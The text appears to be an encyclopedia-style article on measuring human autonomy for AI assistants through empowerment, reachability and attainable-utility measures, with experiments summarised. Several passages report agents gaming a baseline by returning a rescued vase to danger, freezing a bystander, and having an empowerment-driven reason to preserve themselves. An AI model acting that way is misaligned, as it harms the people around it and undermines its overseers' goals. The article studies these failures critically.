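# Preserving reachable states or preserving achievable goals as measures of human autonomy

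## What it means to keep a person's options open

In research on AI assistants, keeping a person's options open means acting so that the person can still do many different things later, whatever they turn out to want. A scheduling program does this when it leaves Thursday free because its user has not decided how to spend it. Some researchers propose this as an aim for AI systems, alongside or in place of the more familiar one of working out what someone wants and providing it.

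One reason for the proposal is that an assistant may not know what a person wants. People change their goals, and the same behaviour can fit several goals, so an assistant that acts on its best guess can do a lot of damage when the guess is wrong. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design an assistant that forms no beliefs at all about what the people around it currently want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) allows a system to estimate someone's preferences, but proposes that the less certain the estimate is, the more the system should favour actions that preserve that person's capacity to shape their own future.

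The other reason to keep a person's options open is that an assistant might know exactly what would be good for them and still have no business deciding it for them. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that obedience is not enough either, because a capable system can change a person's intentions and then follow the changed ones. They want designers to treat preserving agency (roughly, a person's power to choose and reach future goals) as an objective separate from satisfying requests.

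Keeping a person's options open is attractive partly because an assistant may not need to know much about what the person wants. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) describe two people in two locked rooms, only one of whom has a key. The person with the key can get to more places, even if they prefer to stay put. An assistant could give the other person a key without first finding out where they want to go.

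An assistant that tries to keep a person's options open must generally compare situations that open some possibilities and close others. To do that it needs a measure, and somebody has to decide what the measure counts as an option. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a classroom exercise in which a volunteer picks between a pen that looks red and a pen that looks blue, both of which hold black ink. Someone who just wants to write can tell the pens apart but has no meaningful choice between them, though the choice might matter to someone who wants a pen to match a notebook. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) makes a similar point that people care whether a room is clean but not where each particle of dust lies. The dust can lie in so many ways that, if a measure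 counts them all, they can outweigh everything the occupant does care about.

It also matters who brings an outcome about. Yang and colleagues observe that a state of the world can remain reachable even when other people or outside forces are entirely responsible for bringing it about. If a guard unlocks a door every day at noon, the corridor beyond it is reachable, but not because of anything the prisoner does.

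Researchers have taken three main approaches to deciding what to count. The first counts what a person can bring about, without considering goals. It usually measures this with empowerment, the maximum amount of information that the person's actions can carry into future states. The second, which includes measures such as attainable utility and individual power, starts from a list of possible goals and scores how well someone could pursue them. The third is the assistance game, in which an assistant tries to serve the person's actual goal while remaining unsure what it is.

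### States, policies and rewards

All three approaches use the same terms, most of which come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent should act to collect reward.

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment that covers every detail the model includes. One model of a living room might include only whether the shelf is tidy. Another might include the position of every ornament, and so have far more states for the same room. An *action* is a choice available to someone in a given state. In the models relevant here, the person and the assistant both act at each step, and the next state depends on both their actions and sometimes on chance.

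A *policy* is a rule for acting. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines it as a mapping from each state to the probabilities of the actions the agent could take there. A model of a human often makes the policy depend on a goal as well, so that it describes what the person would do in a given state if they wanted to see a friend, or if they wanted to sleep. An assistant with such a model can work out how well someone would fare with goals they do not hold.

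A *reward function* gives a number to what happens at each step, and the *value function* adds up the rewards that someone can expect from a state onwards if they follow a particular policy. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the value of state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that could happen under the policy, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps from now adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the value of the present state. In this framework, a state has value only relative to a reward function and a policy, so the same state can be worth a lot to someone who acts sensibly and very little to someone who does not.

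A *goal* is a condition that a person might want to be true. Heitzig and Potham represent it simply as a set of states. For example, the goal of being at a friend's house is the set of all states in which the person is there. Some goals concern what happens along the way, such as never entering a certain room. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that these can also be represented as sets of states if each state includes a record of how the world got there. A reward function can also represent a goal and, unlike a set of states, can express degrees of achievement. The *goal family* is the list of possible goals used to compute a measure. The *goal weights* are the numbers that set how much each goal counts, either as probabilities or as degrees of importance.

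### Information, in bits

Measures that leave out goals use information theory, the mathematics of communication, to express how much difference a person makes.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. If the possible outcomes of some event $X$ have probabilities $p(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, since there is nothing to be uncertain about, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten comes out at about 0.47 bits. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, the same as two tosses of a fair coin.

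*Mutual information* measures how far knowledge of one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

The last term is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for someone who knows $X$. Suppose a person tosses a fair coin and sets a light switch to on for heads and off for tails. If the lamp always follows the switch, knowing the switch's position removes all uncertainty about the lamp, and the mutual information between them is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the wire is cut and the lamp goes on and off at random, knowing the switch's position removes none of the uncertainty, and the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the connection is loose and the lamp matches the switch nine times in ten, the mutual information is about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

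This makes mutual information a natural measure of influence, but it can be high even when the influence is of a kind nobody would want. If an electrician wires the lamp backwards, so that it lights exactly when the switch is off, the mutual information is still a full bit, but a person who doesn't know about the wiring will get the wrong result every time.

### Autonomy and welfare

Protecting a person's options is supposed to benefit them, and that benefit could be autonomy or welfare. *Autonomy* means directing one's own life by one's own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as a capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. *Welfare* is how well a person's life goes for them.

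The standard illustration of the difference is the patient who refuses life-sustaining treatment, which Wall mentions in *Autonomy and Options*, an essay on how much choice a self-directed life requires. Most people think the doctor must respect the refusal even if treatment would plainly be in the patient's best interests. On that view, autonomy is a barrier to paternalism, which means overriding someone's decisions for their own good. Wall sets this view aside and treats autonomy as one of several ingredients of welfare. This claim is limited, since a person can gain autonomy and still be worse off overall.

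Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, draws the same line by listing autonomy and wellbeing as separate things for a model to attend to. Autonomy covers the user's right to make decisions within their own life and purview. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should attempt the fix as requested. Under wellbeing, Claude should attend to the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic.

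Choice and wellbeing do tend to go together. Unemployed people and retired people are both out of work, yet their wellbeing differs greatly. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) proposes that choice explains much of the difference, since unemployment is involuntary by definition and retirement often is not. The wellbeing of people who retired against their will is closer to that of the unemployed. This fits the proposal well, although people forced out of work may also differ from willing retirees in other ways, such as health or money. But *Position* (2026), which calls for language models that serve long-term well-being, cites research linking self-focused attention to depression and anxiety, and warns that unfettered choice guided solely by self-interest does not necessarily benefit people.

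Strictly speaking, a measure of options measures something closer to freedom than to autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move someone to act are really theirs. A manipulator could leave all of a victim's options open and still control which one they choose, and the number of options would not reflect this loss of autonomy.

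A self-directed life seems to need some options. Wall discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit. Nobody pushed or tricked him, and his mind is sound, but he cannot lead his life on his own terms there. Wall also imagines a person whose life happens to match what they want, although they had no control over whether it would. This person may be perfectly content, but they could not have shaped their life differently, and Wall thinks this makes them less autonomous.

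More options do not necessarily mean more autonomy. Wall rejects the rule that people should have as many and as varied options as possible. Some options are so enticing that they draw people off the course they had chosen, and the sirens' songs are the extreme case. Wall also holds that the quality of the options matters, meaning both whether the person sees them as worth pursuing and whether they really are. The first depends on the person's own outlook, but the second requires a judgement about what is good, and an assistant that relied on that judgement would come closer to deciding for the person.

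A measure of options can therefore track autonomy without tracking welfare. Making the only available outcome more pleasant raises welfare without adding an option. Adding an alternative that the person would never take can increase their control over their life without making them any happier. The best measure of autonomy may also depend on how autonomy is defined. In *Autonomy as Non-Alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, Enoch (2020) distinguishes sovereignty, which is having the final word on a matter, from non-alienation, which is harmony between one's life and one's deep commitments. Wall's lucky person has non-alienation without sovereignty. Counting options looks like an attempt to measure sovereignty, whereas non-alienation depends much more on which options the person has.

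### Three menus

A small example makes the disagreement concrete. A *menu* is the set of options open to a person, and an assistant can arrange someone's free day so that they face one of three menus:

- Menu one offers eight different arrangements of the ornaments on a shelf.
- Menu two offers a visit to a friend, a day at work, or a rest at home.
- Menu three offers a single outcome, an especially comfortable rest.

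The person always gets the option they pick from the menu. They might have any one of four goals: an arranged shelf, the visit, work, or rest. Any of the eight arrangements satisfies someone who wants an arranged shelf. An option is worth 1 if it achieves the person's goal and 0 otherwise, except that the comfortable rest is worth 1.5 to someone who wants rest.

| Outcome | Wants an arranged shelf | Wants the visit | Wants work | Wants rest |
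|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight arrangements (menu one) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit (menu two) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Work (menu two) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary rest (menu two) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Comfortable rest (menu three) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The three approaches rank these menus differently. They differ on whether eight arrangements of a shelf count as eight options or one, and on whether the extra half point for a comfortable rest should count when that rest is the person's only option.

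The ranking matters partly because it bears on which measure tracks autonomy more closely. Intuitively, menu two leaves the person most in charge of their day, so a measure that ranks the shelf higher needs justification. But menu two comes out ahead only because someone wrote a list of four goals that counts the visit, work and rest separately and the eight arrangements as one.

That leads to the other question, whether goal weights are welfare judgements in disguise. Mitelut and colleagues are open about their answer. They define a person's agency at time $t$ as a sum over the available goals,

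$$F_t = \sum_{i=1}^{k} f(g_{i,t})$$

where $f$ scores each goal by its usefulness to the person's long-term well-being and by the person's capacity to achieve it, and they admit only goals that promote well-being to the list in the first place. Most proposals are less explicit, and the same numbers can come from very different reasoning. A designer who gives the arranged shelf a weight close to zero might have data showing that hardly anyone spends a free day that way, or might simply think it a poor way to spend one.

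## The first view: protect what a person can bring about, whatever they want

A designer can avoid deciding how much an arranged shelf is worth by leaving goals out of the measure and counting only what a person can bring about. The argument for this starts with how hard it is to work out what someone wants.

People's goals change. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that people also pursue their goals imperfectly and do not always know what those goals are. An assistant may also have to choose from a list of possible goals that a programmer wrote in advance, and the right one may not be on the list.

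An assistant that guesses a person's goal wrongly can stop them from reaching it. In *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) simulated a person walking to a square on a grid while an assistant moved heavy blocks. The assistant could not see which square the person wanted, and it sometimes put a block on that square. The person then stopped beside the block and waited. Because the person was no longer moving, the assistant learned nothing more about where they wanted to go, and both stayed stuck until time ran out.

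Even if a robot correctly guesses what someone wants, it still has to choose how to help. Du and colleagues imagine someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person to the other end. Both achieve the goal, but someone who is carried has no part in achieving it.

A positive argument for this view is that some things are useful whatever a person wants. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open and have not imagined their lives with and without one. Salge and colleagues think people prefer being rich, healthy and free for a similar reason, which they call preparedness. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External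 Rewards*, build on the hypothesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals tend to want some of the same things along the way, such as resources or their own survival. AI safety researchers usually discuss this as a danger, since an AI system might seize those things for itself. Franzmeyer and colleagues use the same hypothesis to argue that an assistant that knows nothing about a person's goals can still help by supplying what most goals require, though they accept that this will not work for every goal.

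### Counting lost states

One way to measure what remains possible is to check which states of the world are still within reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed such a measure to stop AI agents from doing needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

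$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps it takes to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. A state that the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. If $\gamma_r$ is below 1, states that take longer to get to have a lower reachability. If it is 1, delay does not matter and reachability is simply the probability of ever getting there.

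A simple safety rule would penalise an agent when it can no longer get back to some baseline state, such as the one it started in. The trouble is that any irreversible change then earns the full penalty. An agent that has broken one vase has nothing more to lose by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore look at every state and average the losses:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

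Here $s_t$ is the present state, $s'_t$ is the baseline state and $|S|$ is the number of states. This measure is called *relative reachability*. Because of the maximum with 0, only losses count. An agent that opens ten new rooms and bricks up an old one is penalized for the lost room and gets no credit for the new ones.

Suppose a room holds ten vases, each either whole or broken. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states, and at the start the agent can reach all of them. If delay does not matter, breaking one vase makes the 512 states in which that vase is whole unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking all ten raises it to 0.999. The penalty grows with the damage, but the first vase accounts for about half of it. Because each state describes all ten vases at once, counting states does not count the things people care about.

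The choice of baseline also matters. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent has a reason to prevent every irreversible change, including changes that people want. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

Another possible baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything. This creates a different problem when the agent's task is to save a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues solve both problems by comparing what happens with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, and by following both versions forward to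 catch delayed effects. In their tests on small grids, relative reachability with this baseline led to neither behaviour.

These formulas use the agent's own policies, so relative reachability protects a person only indirectly, by keeping many outcomes possible. Empowerment is more specific because it measures what a particular agent's actions can change.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, looked for a quantity that any creature would benefit from increasing. More sugar gives a bacterium more time to move around and reproduce, higher status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and more money gives a person more opportunities. In each case, the creature gains options. Similarly, players of the board game Othello improved their strategy once they discovered the value of having many legal moves.

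Counting actions is not enough, however, because different actions can have the same result and the same action can have different results. Klyubin and colleagues use information theory to deal with both. They define empowerment as

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n})$$

where $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions starting now and $S_{t+n}$ is what the agent's sensors register $n$ steps later. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing among the sequences. Engineers know this quantity as *channel capacity*, the most information that a line of communication can carry when the sender uses it as well as possible. In this case the agent is the sender, its actions are the message, and it receives the message later through its own senses.

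Because the formula takes a maximum, empowerment depends on what agents could do, not on what they are likely to do. A person who never leaves the house has as much empowerment as an otherwise identical neighbour who goes out every night.

In a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, the calculation becomes very simple. Someone who knows the actions has no uncertainty left about the outcome, so the second term of the mutual information, $H(S \mid A)$, is 0, and empowerment is the largest possible entropy of the outcome. With $N$ distinguishable outcomes, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely. An agent can always make them equally likely by picking one sequence of actions for each outcome and choosing among those sequences at random. Empowerment is then

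$$\mathcal{E} = \log_2 N$$

For the three menus from the free day, this gives:

| Menu | Distinguishable outcomes | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| One: eight arrangements of the ornaments | 8 | $\log_2 8$ = 3 bits |
| Two: visit, work or rest | 3 | $\log_2 3$ ≈ 1.58 bits |
| Three: an especially comfortable rest | 1 | $\log_2 1$ = 0 bits |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore offer the ornaments. The comfort of the third menu does not add to empowerment, because the formula has no term for pleasantness.

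The result depends on what counts as a different outcome. Klyubin and colleagues count two outcomes as different if the agent can perceive the difference. Turning a page with the left hand has the same effect on the page as turning it with the right, but the reader can feel which hand moved, so the outcomes are different. Similarly, a person at the shelf has eight options as long as they can tell the arrangements apart. If the model records only whether the shelf is tidy, the eight outcomes become one and the first menu drops to 0 bits. So a designer who leaves out goals still has to choose how much detail to include in the description of the world.

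### Noise and delay

Chance can lower empowerment. Suppose the friend in the second menu cancels half the time, and the person then rests at home. Someone who finds the person resting can no longer tell whether they chose to rest or chose the visit. Empowerment falls from 1.58 bits to 1.17 bits, the amount that 2.25 perfectly reliable options would give.

Suppose instead that when the friend cancels, the person ends up alone in a café. No other option leads to the café, so you can still tell from the outcome which option they picked. Empowerment therefore stays at 1.58 bits, even though the visit fails just as often. Noise lowers empowerment only when different options can lead to the same outcome. As with the lamp wired backwards, empowerment does not depend on whether the person gets what they wanted.

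The score also depends on the number of steps $n$, or the *time horizon*. On an open grid where a person can stay put or step in one of four directions, they can reach 5 squares within one step, 13 within two and 25 within three, which gives scores of 2.32, 3.70 and 4.64 bits. With a horizon of three steps, locking a door four steps away doesn't change the score.

Very long horizons have the opposite drawback, because they can hide differences between positions. In an empty room of four squares by four, a person can get from any square to any other in at most six steps. With a horizon of six, all 16 squares are therefore reachable from every position, so every position scores 4 bits and the middle no longer scores higher than a corner.

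### From the robot's options to the person's

Early research used empowerment to motivate the agent itself. Salge and colleagues note that an agent with no empowerment is effectively dead, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a built-in reason to stay alive. That may be useful in a simulated animal, but it would be worrying in a household robot.

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) applied the idea to the people around the robot as well. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to avoid harming people, obey them and protect itself. Salge and Polani doubt that a real robot could follow such rules in words, because even lawyers disagree about what counts as harm, so they propose calculations instead. A robot would protect itself by maintaining its own empowerment, and protect a human partner by maintaining the partner's. They propose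 a similar approach to how a robot should respond to what people do. They tested this only in small proof-of-principle scenarios and did not present it as a complete account of ethical behaviour.

Du and colleagues then tested the approach with real people. They train an assistant with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

where $R_{\text{original}}$ covers the assistant's other duties, such as not crashing into things, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets how much the person's empowerment counts. They illustrate it with a robot that controls four doors. It opens two of them and leaves the others shut, because one of those is too small for the person and the other leads to a place that they can already get to.

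In their first experiment, Du and colleagues used the grid with heavy blocks. The simulated person started in a corner behind two blocks, or in the centre with a block on each side. They ran 100 trials with random goals to compare assistants that infer the goal with assistants that maximise empowerment. The average step counts in brackets exclude failed trials.

| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
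|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Maximises a quick approximation of empowerment | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

Goal inference worked better when the list of possible goals was short and correct, because the person always reached the goal and took fewer steps than with the empowerment-maximising assistant. When the list was wrong or very long, goal inference failed up to half the time, while the empowerment-maximising assistant always succeeded. This supports the argument from bad guesses, but only in a world where the person's only problem is being trapped by blocks, since removing them makes almost any goal easier to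 reach.

The quick approximation in the last row was necessary because computing empowerment takes too long for an assistant that must react in real time. The program simulates random futures and measures the variance of their final states. Variance measures how spread out the outcomes are rather than how many there are, so two outcomes far apart can score higher than twenty close together.

For their study with real people, Du and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twenty participants played 50 rounds with each of two computer copilots, which could override the player's controls. Neither copilot could see the landing site. Both earned a reward for landing there, and one also earned a bonus for the player's approximate empowerment. Participants landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus copilot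 and 17% of the time with the other, a statistically significant difference.

This is good evidence that the bonus helped, but it does not show that empowerment alone is enough, because both copilots also had a reward for the task. When the bonus was too large, the copilot just hovered. It also does not clearly show that participants gained autonomy. On a seven-point scale, they rated the bonus copilot 4.7 and the other copilot 3.6 for leaving them sufficient control, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of survey questions. Their comments suggest that the bonus copilot kept the craft steadier but left them less control over the side thrusters. They seem to have gained control over where the craft went by giving up some control over its engines, and a measure of where the craft ends up would not include that loss.

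Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted an assistant that could learn just by watching, whereas Du's needs a simulator in which to try out what the person might do. Their assistant estimates how many states another agent, the leader, can reach within $n$ steps. In larger worlds it uses the entropy of the leader's future state or, more simply, of the leader's next action. In a deterministic world, the entropy of the future state equals the mutual information in the definition of empowerment, calculated for the leader's actual behavior rather than the behavior that would maximize it.

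In one of their tests, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. Helpers that had a long horizon and gave weight to the future learned to do this, but those that had a short horizon and gave the future little weight did not. In another test, the leader could reach an apple at the end of a corridor without help, but a helper with a short horizon blocked the entrance. A corridor offers few places to go, so keeping the leader out of it kept the leader's score high. A longer horizon fixed the problem, but someone has to know in advance how long it needs to be.

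Two harder tests were more encouraging. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to pick it. A helper rewarded only for how much choice of actions the leader had helped it collect about as many apples as a helper that shared the leader's reward did. In the other, a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers, and the leader got caught less often than when the helpers shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that this is because the amount of choice the leader has changes from moment to moment and gives the helpers constant feedback, whereas captures are rare. All the leaders in these tests were computer programs.

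### Influence that people actually use

Measuring choice by the entropy of a person's actual behavior has the odd result that someone who knows what they want counts as having less choice than someone who cannot decide, even when both have the same options. Suppose a person faces the second menu and picks the visit 98 times in 100, and work and rest once each. Their empowerment is still 1.58 bits, since all three options are open, but the entropy of what they do is only about 0.16 bits.

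Myers and colleagues deliberately adopt a measure of this kind, which they call *effective empowerment*. It is the mutual information between a person's present action and a future state, given how the person and the assistant actually behave, summed over time with later moments counting for less. They argue that it is easier to estimate, because an assistant only has to learn from behaviour it can observe. They also think it is more useful, because it favours the states a person is trying to reach over states nobody would visit. That is a real advantage over the original definition, but it comes from making the measure depend on the person's goals, which the original left out. The assistant never specifies a goal, but what it protects depends on the person's habits, which depend largely on what the person wants.

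The method trains neural networks to distinguish future states that followed from a given situation from those taken from elsewhere in the data. One network is given the human's latest action and another is not. If knowing the action makes the future much easier to predict, then the action mattered, and the assistant is rewarded for bringing about a situation where it did.

This was a clear technical advance in 2024. Myers and colleagues repeated the block-moving task with up to ten blocks. Du's method did well with two blocks, but on the harder versions it did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested the assistants in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a program that imitated a human player. In a cramped kitchen, pairs with the new assistant scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 for a random assistant, 39.2 for one that inferred the player's reward, and 5.1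 for Du's method. In a ring-shaped kitchen the gap was much smaller, as pairs with the new assistant scored 8.4 and those with the random one scored 6.0. No people took part in either test.

### A test with programmers

The following year, some of the same researchers turned to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from a common annoyance with coding assistants, which is that a programmer accepts a big block of suggested code and then has to find and fix the part that rests on a wrong assumption. The researchers train an assistant to write only what is obvious and to stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

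Their training method takes a finished program, cuts it off at a random point, and asks a language model how likely the next stretch of text is. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch for which

$$-\log \hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta$$

A token is a word or a piece of one, $\hat\pi$ is the probability the model assigns, and $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\eta$ at 0.32, the assistant keeps writing while the whole suggestion's probability is above about 0.80. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.5, the running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.81 and 0.41, so the assistant writes three tokens and leaves the fourth to the human.

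Empowerment measures a person's influence on the future, which cannot exceed the uncertainty about what they will do next. If everyone can predict the programmer's next line, writing it gives them almost no influence, and the assistant may as well write it for them. However, uncertainty does not guarantee influence. A variable's name is hard to predict but makes no difference to what the program does, so an assistant that stops at every unpredictable point will hand over some choices like this.

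Ellis and colleagues first tested the method on 554 competitive programming problems, with a larger language model playing the human. With a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems with empowerment training and at most 7.0% with any alternative. With a different model playing the human, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%. Language models also wrote the training programs, so this stage involved no human text or judgement.

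The researchers then recruited 18 people, each of whom worked on one of two Python problems. Participants worked alone for 25 minutes and with each of two assistants for 15 minutes. One assistant had the empowerment training, this time with a looser threshold of 4. The other was the same model without that training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

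| | Empowerment training | No training, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletions were all statistically significant. Participants also found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant 61% of the time, but the group was so small that this could easily be chance.

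The study shows that people liked an assistant that interrupted less and left more of the work to them. It cannot show that empowerment was the reason, because the trained assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, and people might have liked an assistant that was brief for some other reason just as much. The participants were also solving short puzzles with an autocomplete tool, and Ellis and colleagues leave more general coding tasks to future work. When an assistant writes a whole program by itself, the important decisions may come long before any particular line of code.

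### Other people in the room

All of these assistants serve one person. Yang and colleagues asked what happens to somebody else who shares the space. They call the effect *bystander disempowerment* and measure it by comparing two assistants in the same environment:

$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant})$$

Here $J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over time with later moments counting less. The reference assistant acts at random. If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant leaves the bystander with less influence than the random one does.

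Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts on five-by-five grids. Each contained a user, a bystander, an assistant, and some walls and boxes. The user and the bystander walked towards goals that moved whenever they reached them. The layouts fell into four groups of 100, which differed in what the assistant could do. In each group, the researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal. The table shows how often the bystander lost influence.

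| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two kinds of assistant differed significantly only in the bottom two rows, where the assistant was most capable. In the last row, the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to do this, because its calculations treated the bystander's movements as random.

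In other layouts the harm was less direct. Some assistants that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the assistant left the box where it was.

That last case shows how much the results depend on the comparison. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander by accident, so an assistant that ignores the bystander can count as disempowering them. Some of the losses in the table are therefore failures to help rather than active harm. Any loss also counts, however small, so the percentages measure how common the effect is but not how serious. Even so, the results count against the idea that empowerment is safe to maximise, because on a crowded grid, increasing one person's control often reduces another's.

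In reply, Yang and colleagues propose adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's and maximising the sum. They tried this on 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what every bystander is able to do, which becomes less realistic as the number of people grows. Someone also has to decide how much each person's control should count. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally and acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to put first.

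## The second view: protect the ability to achieve many possible goals

Suppose someone can move a speck of dust to any of 1,024 places in a room but cannot clean the room. If they can see where the speck ends up, their empowerment is 10 bits. Someone in an identical room who can either clean it or leave it dirty has only 1 bit, yet nearly everyone would rather be able to clean the room. The second view therefore measures a person's ability to bring about broad conditions that somebody might want, such as a clean room.

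Heitzig and Potham make the same objection in terms of power. They regard the capability to attain goals as a key part of power, and they argue that an amount of information cannot be clearly interpreted as such a capability.

Counting goals also gives more sensible results for the room with ten vases. When a measure counts reachable states, breaking the first vase incurs about half of the largest possible penalty. If the measure instead counts ten goals, each satisfied when a different vase is whole, breaking any vase removes one of the ten goals, so the tenth vase matters as much as the first.

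A designer can have a robot protect its ability to achieve many goals without knowing which goal is the right one. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, imagine a robot in a factory. Spilt paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine with every goal that needs the machine. If serious damage usually affects many goals, a robot that protects its ability to achieve a varied list of goals will probably also protect its ability to achieve goals that are not on the list. This works only if the ability to achieve the listed goals is connected with the ability to achieve the others.

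### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues' method is called *attainable utility preservation*. The designers give an agent a task reward function $R$, which they expect to be incomplete or wrong in places. They also give it a set of *auxiliary reward functions*, $R_1, R_2$ and so on, which represent other goals the agent could pursue. The designers can generate these functions at random, and the set need not include the goal they actually have in mind.

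For each auxiliary reward function the agent learns a number, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$. This is the most reward it could expect to collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then devoted itself entirely to $R_i$, with later rewards counting for less. Before acting, the agent compares these numbers with what they would be if it did nothing for one step, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

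The size of the numbers in a reward function is arbitrary. Multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by 100 would make the penalty a hundred times larger without changing anything in the world. The method therefore divides the penalty by a scaling term, usually the total that the agent could attain after doing nothing:

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}$$

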